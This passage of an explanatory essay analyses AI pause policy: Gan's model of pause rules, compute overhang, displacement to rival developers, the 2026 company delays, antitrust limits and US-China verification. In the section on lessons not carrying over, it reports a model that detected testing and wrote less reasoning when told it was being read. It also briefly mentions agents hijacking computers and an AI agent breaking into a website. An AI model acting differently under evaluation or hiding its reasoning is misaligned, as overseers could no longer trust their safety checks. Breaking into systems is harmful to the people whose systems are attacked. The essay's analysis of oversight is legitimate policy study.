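The rules that move computing power into safety research early do best. A pause that gives all of it to customers achieves much less with the same delay. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the total risk by 5 percentage points and the lag would raise it by 17, because both make people spend longer with dangerous models.

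The poor results for the cap are surprising, since the AI Futures Project likes this option best. In Gan's version, a company develops at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows down. It spends most of the extra year near the end, when a very dangerous model is already in use and little development is left to benefit from the new safety knowledge. Learn-then-replay meets the same cap with the same delay, but leaves a risk of 2 percent instead of 65 percent if research is as productive as assumed. So a cap isn't enough by itself, and a regulator also has to consider how companies meet it. A hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would never exceed the cap, but would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

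The AI Futures Project disagrees about timing, with good reason: it thinks extra months are worth more late in the process, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues for moving slowly through the critical range of capabilities, where work on reducing risk achieves most. Gan's model partly supports this view. In a version where safety research speeds up as computing power grows, the cap leaves a risk of only about 1 percent, the lowest of all the rules. The same kind of rule can therefore be the best or the worst in the table, depending on whether safety research speeds up in this way, which nobody has measured.

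Evidence about the productivity of safety research would also reduce how much customers lose from a slowdown. A regulator that knew only that productivity was at least 0.69 would have to choose the plan under which customers lose 13 percent of services over five years. If it could rule out productivity below 1, it could choose the plan under which they lose 4 percent.

### If the lessons don't carry over

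Learn-then-replay relies on studying a relatively weak model to control much stronger ones. It fails if the lessons don't apply to the stronger models, as happened when methods from Anthropic's automated researchers worked on small models but not on a commercial one.

Safety checks can also become less reliable as models improve. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When researchers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. Testing behaviour and reading a model's reasoning are two of the main ways to check a model's safety, so a year spent refining them on older models might have been worth less than it seemed.

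If half of what researchers learn stops applying by the end of the 18-month path, Gan finds that learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, slightly more than he assumes. Losing lessons this way favors a later pause, because its lessons have less time to go out of date. A later pause becomes clearly better if stronger models also make safety research more productive. When productivity triples over the 18 months and half of all lessons are lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to the ninth month. The later pause leaves a 27 percent risk, and an immediate one leaves 30 percent.

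That is a small gain for a plan that requires people to recognise the right moment. A late pause also can't undo a month in which the hazard rate exceeded the cap. With these assumptions, no 12-month pause of this kind, whenever it started, would keep the hazard rate below 0.0492. An immediate pause would have to last almost three years to do so.

### If chips pile up during a pause

Chip factories would keep running if AI companies paused. If computing power kept doubling every six months, a company would come out of a one-year pause with four times as much as before. In Gan's model, this would make its research only twice as fast, because of the square-root relationship described earlier. This stored-up capacity for sudden progress is often called an overhang.

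In the model, an overhang makes an early pause safer. A one-year pause at the start would lower the total risk by about 5 percentage points, even if nobody learned anything during it, because the company would later pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Starting the pause after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the AI in use during the wait would already be too dangerous.

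This result depends on the assumption that a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. I doubt that, since hurrying leaves less time to learn from each model's mistakes. Gan acknowledges that if hurrying made each advance riskier, catching up after a pause could increase the danger.

The overhang is most worrying if a pause ends suddenly. The AI Futures Project compares unused chips to "dry tinder", which could feed a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. It proposes letting countries destroy the computing power of any country that breaks the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that waiting even a few days to do so could be fatal.

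The chips might not pile up so quickly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that better models bring in revenue and attract investors, so a pause in AI progress could also slow hardware purchases. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that growth in compute was likely to slow anyway, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors would want to see results before paying for the next one.

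Slower growth in computing power would make a sudden restart less dangerous but would also leave less for safety research afterwards. If computing power doubled every 12 months instead of every six, following the old development path after a one-year pause would take a quarter of the available computing power instead of an eighth. In Gan's model, this difference raises the productivity required for learn-then-replay by only a few percent.

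Learn-then-replay also limits what a company can do with its new chips, because the company has to keep to the old pace when it restarts. After an ordinary pause, a company could immediately use all of its extra computing power to catch up, unless the rules also limited how fast development could resume.

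## Can one company or country slow down alone?

If the soap factory closes for a month, its customers will buy soap from another factory, and a different town will get the smoke. Economists who study carbon taxes call this leakage. Something similar could happen if one AI developer slowed down while its rivals did not. Slowing might then hurt that developer a lot and protect almost nobody. If the rivals were less careful, people could be in more danger than before.

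### When the work moves to a rival

Suppose a developer plans 100 projects, each of which would add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Cancelling them all would remove one percentage point of risk, but suppose rivals respond by taking on 80 extra projects. If each of those is as risky as the ones cancelled, the total risk falls by only 0.2 points. If each is one and a half times as risky, the total rises by 0.2 points.

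But rivals also learn from the developer. They read its papers, hire its staff and sometimes train their own models on its models' answers, which is called distillation. Suppose 20 of the projects that rivals had already planned depended on methods they would have copied from the developer. If the developer slows down, those projects disappear too.

| Extra projects at rivals | Risk of each rival project | Change in total risk without copying | Change if rivals also lose 20 copied projects |
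|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The same | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |
| 40 | 1.5 times as high | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| 80 | The same | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 80 | 1.5 times as high | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |
| 80 | 3 times as high | +1.4 points | +0.8 points |

In general, a developer makes the world safer by slowing down if *r* × (*m* − *s*) is less than 1. Here *r* is the risk of a rival's project divided by the risk of the developer's, *m* is the share of the developer's work that moves to rivals, and *s* is the amount of rival work that depends on copying the developer, divided by the amount of the developer's own work.

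Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but there is some evidence that *s* is not zero. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic removed details from METR's report on the grounds that they could help competitors go faster, which assumes that competitors would use them. But rivals can also copy safety methods, so a developer that stopped publishing those might make its rivals more dangerous.

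When one developer slows down, how much of its AI development work moves to rivals depends on what it does with its chips and staff. If it closes, rivals can hire the staff and rent the chips. If it uses both for safety research and keeps selling its existing models, rivals can take much less.

The delay a company can cause by stopping alone also depends on the size of its lead. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the most advanced AI arrives six weeks later. If it stops for a year, the delay is still only about three months, because the runner-up catches up in that time and then moves ahead.

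### What stopped in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it strengthened its training environments and monitored more of them. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up at the same time, though Meta might have done so even if OpenAI had not paused.

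In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called a delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

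Anthropic kept its resources instead of releasing them to rivals. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to security, monitoring and other safety work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for saying it had delayed training from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of "more than a month", which it explained as protection against theft of the model. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares went on sale. The blog accepts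 that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The continued releases aren't a good reason to dismiss the delay, because a company that kept its customers while slowing its training would be doing what the displacement argument recommends. But a delay that costs little is poor evidence that the company would accept an expensive one. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is hard to interpret because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

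An earlier case was a tougher test of whether a company can slow down alone. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is accurate, Anthropic was willing to sacrifice some of its lead to be cautious, and its rivals used the time to catch up.

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models took 10 weeks to build, a two-week wait would stretch that to 12 weeks at most, while a 10-week wait could stretch it to 20 and halve the pace. Safety research is exempt, and for now Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research.

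### The calls for everyone to slow down

The employees' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. Someone who thinks it is too early to slow down can still want the tools to do so to exist. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes how the attack on Hugging Face changed the debate over the letter by making many people far more alarmed.

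The attack was also one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for changing his mind about the speed of AI development, along with the fact that AI had begun to help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believed that today's models could, and that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how productive the work is, as it does in Gan's model.

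Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is the only one a company can take alone.

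Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that he also warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said developers "can slow down any time they want to" as part of demanding that they take responsibility for themselves, according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026).

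Bessent was right that no law forces a company to train its next model in November instead of January. But a company can slow only itself, and how much that helps depends largely on what its rivals do. Companies would all have to slow together to avoid being displaced by a rival, and the law makes that difficult.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Suppose a town has two soap factories that each make four tons, and the owners agree to make only two tons each. The smoke and the supply of soap both fall by half. The price of soap might rise from $100 to $130 a ton, and the owners would keep the increase. A court would have trouble telling whether they had made a pact to protect their neighbours or a cartel to overcharge their customers.

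For this reason, such agreements are hard to defend under American antitrust (competition) law. An agreement between AI developers to run the same safety tests would probably be easier to defend than one to improve their models more slowly, because slower improvement directly limits what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says he wants an antitrust waiver, the kind of exemption Senator Hawley opposes.

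The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce competition law, seems unlikely to support a pacing agreement. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the dangers their products may pose to consumers. Trump has also appointed its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to a new "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. This doesn't show how the FTC would treat a pacing agreement, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to approve one without written permission.

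A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't making a deal with each other. It would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the result would still be a cartel, with the government keeping new competitors out. It also doubts that the evaluators are independent, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

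The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it is a better reason to draft the law carefully than to have no law. The law could spare start-ups by limiting only the most capable models, and a public agency could choose and pay the evaluators. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the prospects for such a law may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Trump could still veto it.

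### The White House accord

So far, the government has backed only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word White House accord. It calls for advanced developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work. It also provides for an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he saw "tremendous self-policing".

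The accord has no legal force. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not directly answer. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, said the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had been more specific about tests and public reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

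None of the reported terms limits how fast anyone develops AI, so a company that slowed down would be no more confident than before that its rivals would too. The provision for outside auditors could eventually help, since a company can't trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. But auditors need good access, and thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers who promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

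### The argument from China

Even a perfect American law would not bind Chinese companies. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins." Opponents of a slowdown argue that if the United States paused, China would take the lead and the world would get equally dangerous AI from a less accountable government.

Amodei uses part of this argument. He thinks a complete pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build very powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down somewhat.

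He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This isn't a neutral estimate, because his company benefits from export controls on its Chinese competitors, though a larger lead would have better supported his case for slowing down. ChinaTalk's slightly longer estimate assumed that China couldn't follow closely behind American companies. If both estimates are right, China would take longer to catch up with a leader that had stopped than its current lag suggests.

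The lead is the number of months China needs to reach the current American level. The table shows how much of that lead would remain after American companies paused, first if China continued at full speed, and then if a third of its progress had depended on following those companies and stopped when they did.

| US lead today | After a 6-month pause, China at full speed | After a 6-month pause, China slowed by a third | After a 12-month pause, China at full speed | After a 12-month pause, China slowed by a third |
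|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Level | 2 months ahead | 6 months behind | 2 months behind |
| 9 months | 3 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 3 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 8 months ahead | Level | 4 months ahead |

Amodei estimates that the United States could pause for six months without falling behind. A year-long pause, which Gan's learn-then-replay plan requires, is much riskier. A country can also use its lead only once, so pausing too early might leave none for an emergency. The argument from China is therefore weak against a delay of a few months but fairly strong against a long delay by one country alone.

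Open models, whose files anyone can download, make long delays harder still. Xiaomi says its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 in September on Artificial Analysis's broad index of AI ability, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. That gap doesn't translate directly into a lead in months. But no government can recall an open model once it is published, so a slowdown at the leading companies would give them only a limited time before careless users had similar systems.

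American companies could keep more of their lead by making their models harder to steal or copy. Amodei wants tighter security, action against distillation and stricter controls on chip exports to China. These measures would reduce the work that a pause displaces, but they would also make an agreement harder to reach. China's state-backed Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan*. Beijing would understandably distrust a proposal for shared caution that came with a plan to hold China back.

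Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to negotiate limits that bind both countries. That seems more promising than simply trying to keep China behind, because it gives China something to gain by agreeing. But a race model described in The New Indian Express suggests that a country that is behind slows down when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence about accidents might achieve more than threats.

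### What a mutual limit would need

The best reply to the argument from China is that the two countries could slow down together. Neither would then lose its position, and the work could move only to smaller competitors. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai supports a pause only if developers in several countries stop together and others can verify that they have. It says a pause at a single laboratory would accomplish much less.

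The hard part of an agreement to slow AI development is verifying that others comply. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries would have struggled to detect them. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by later treaties, but that a data centre training a more capable AI looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

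Inspectors inside the data centre would have a better chance, since they could see how a company was using its chips. OpenAI has suggested that developers also publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and track progress by how fast it improves. This would give countries a number to negotiate over, but they would have to trust the companies' figures, and measuring only pretraining would miss any abilities a model gained later. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible cap on how much smarter than people AI may become. That would need an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, which is probably harder than counting chips.

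The United States and China have agreed on much less than this. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes both as part of an eight-point agreement mainly about trade and diplomacy.

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the warning channel as still being set up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

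Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely example is an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about such a break-in, and governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about incidents they haven't heard about themselves.
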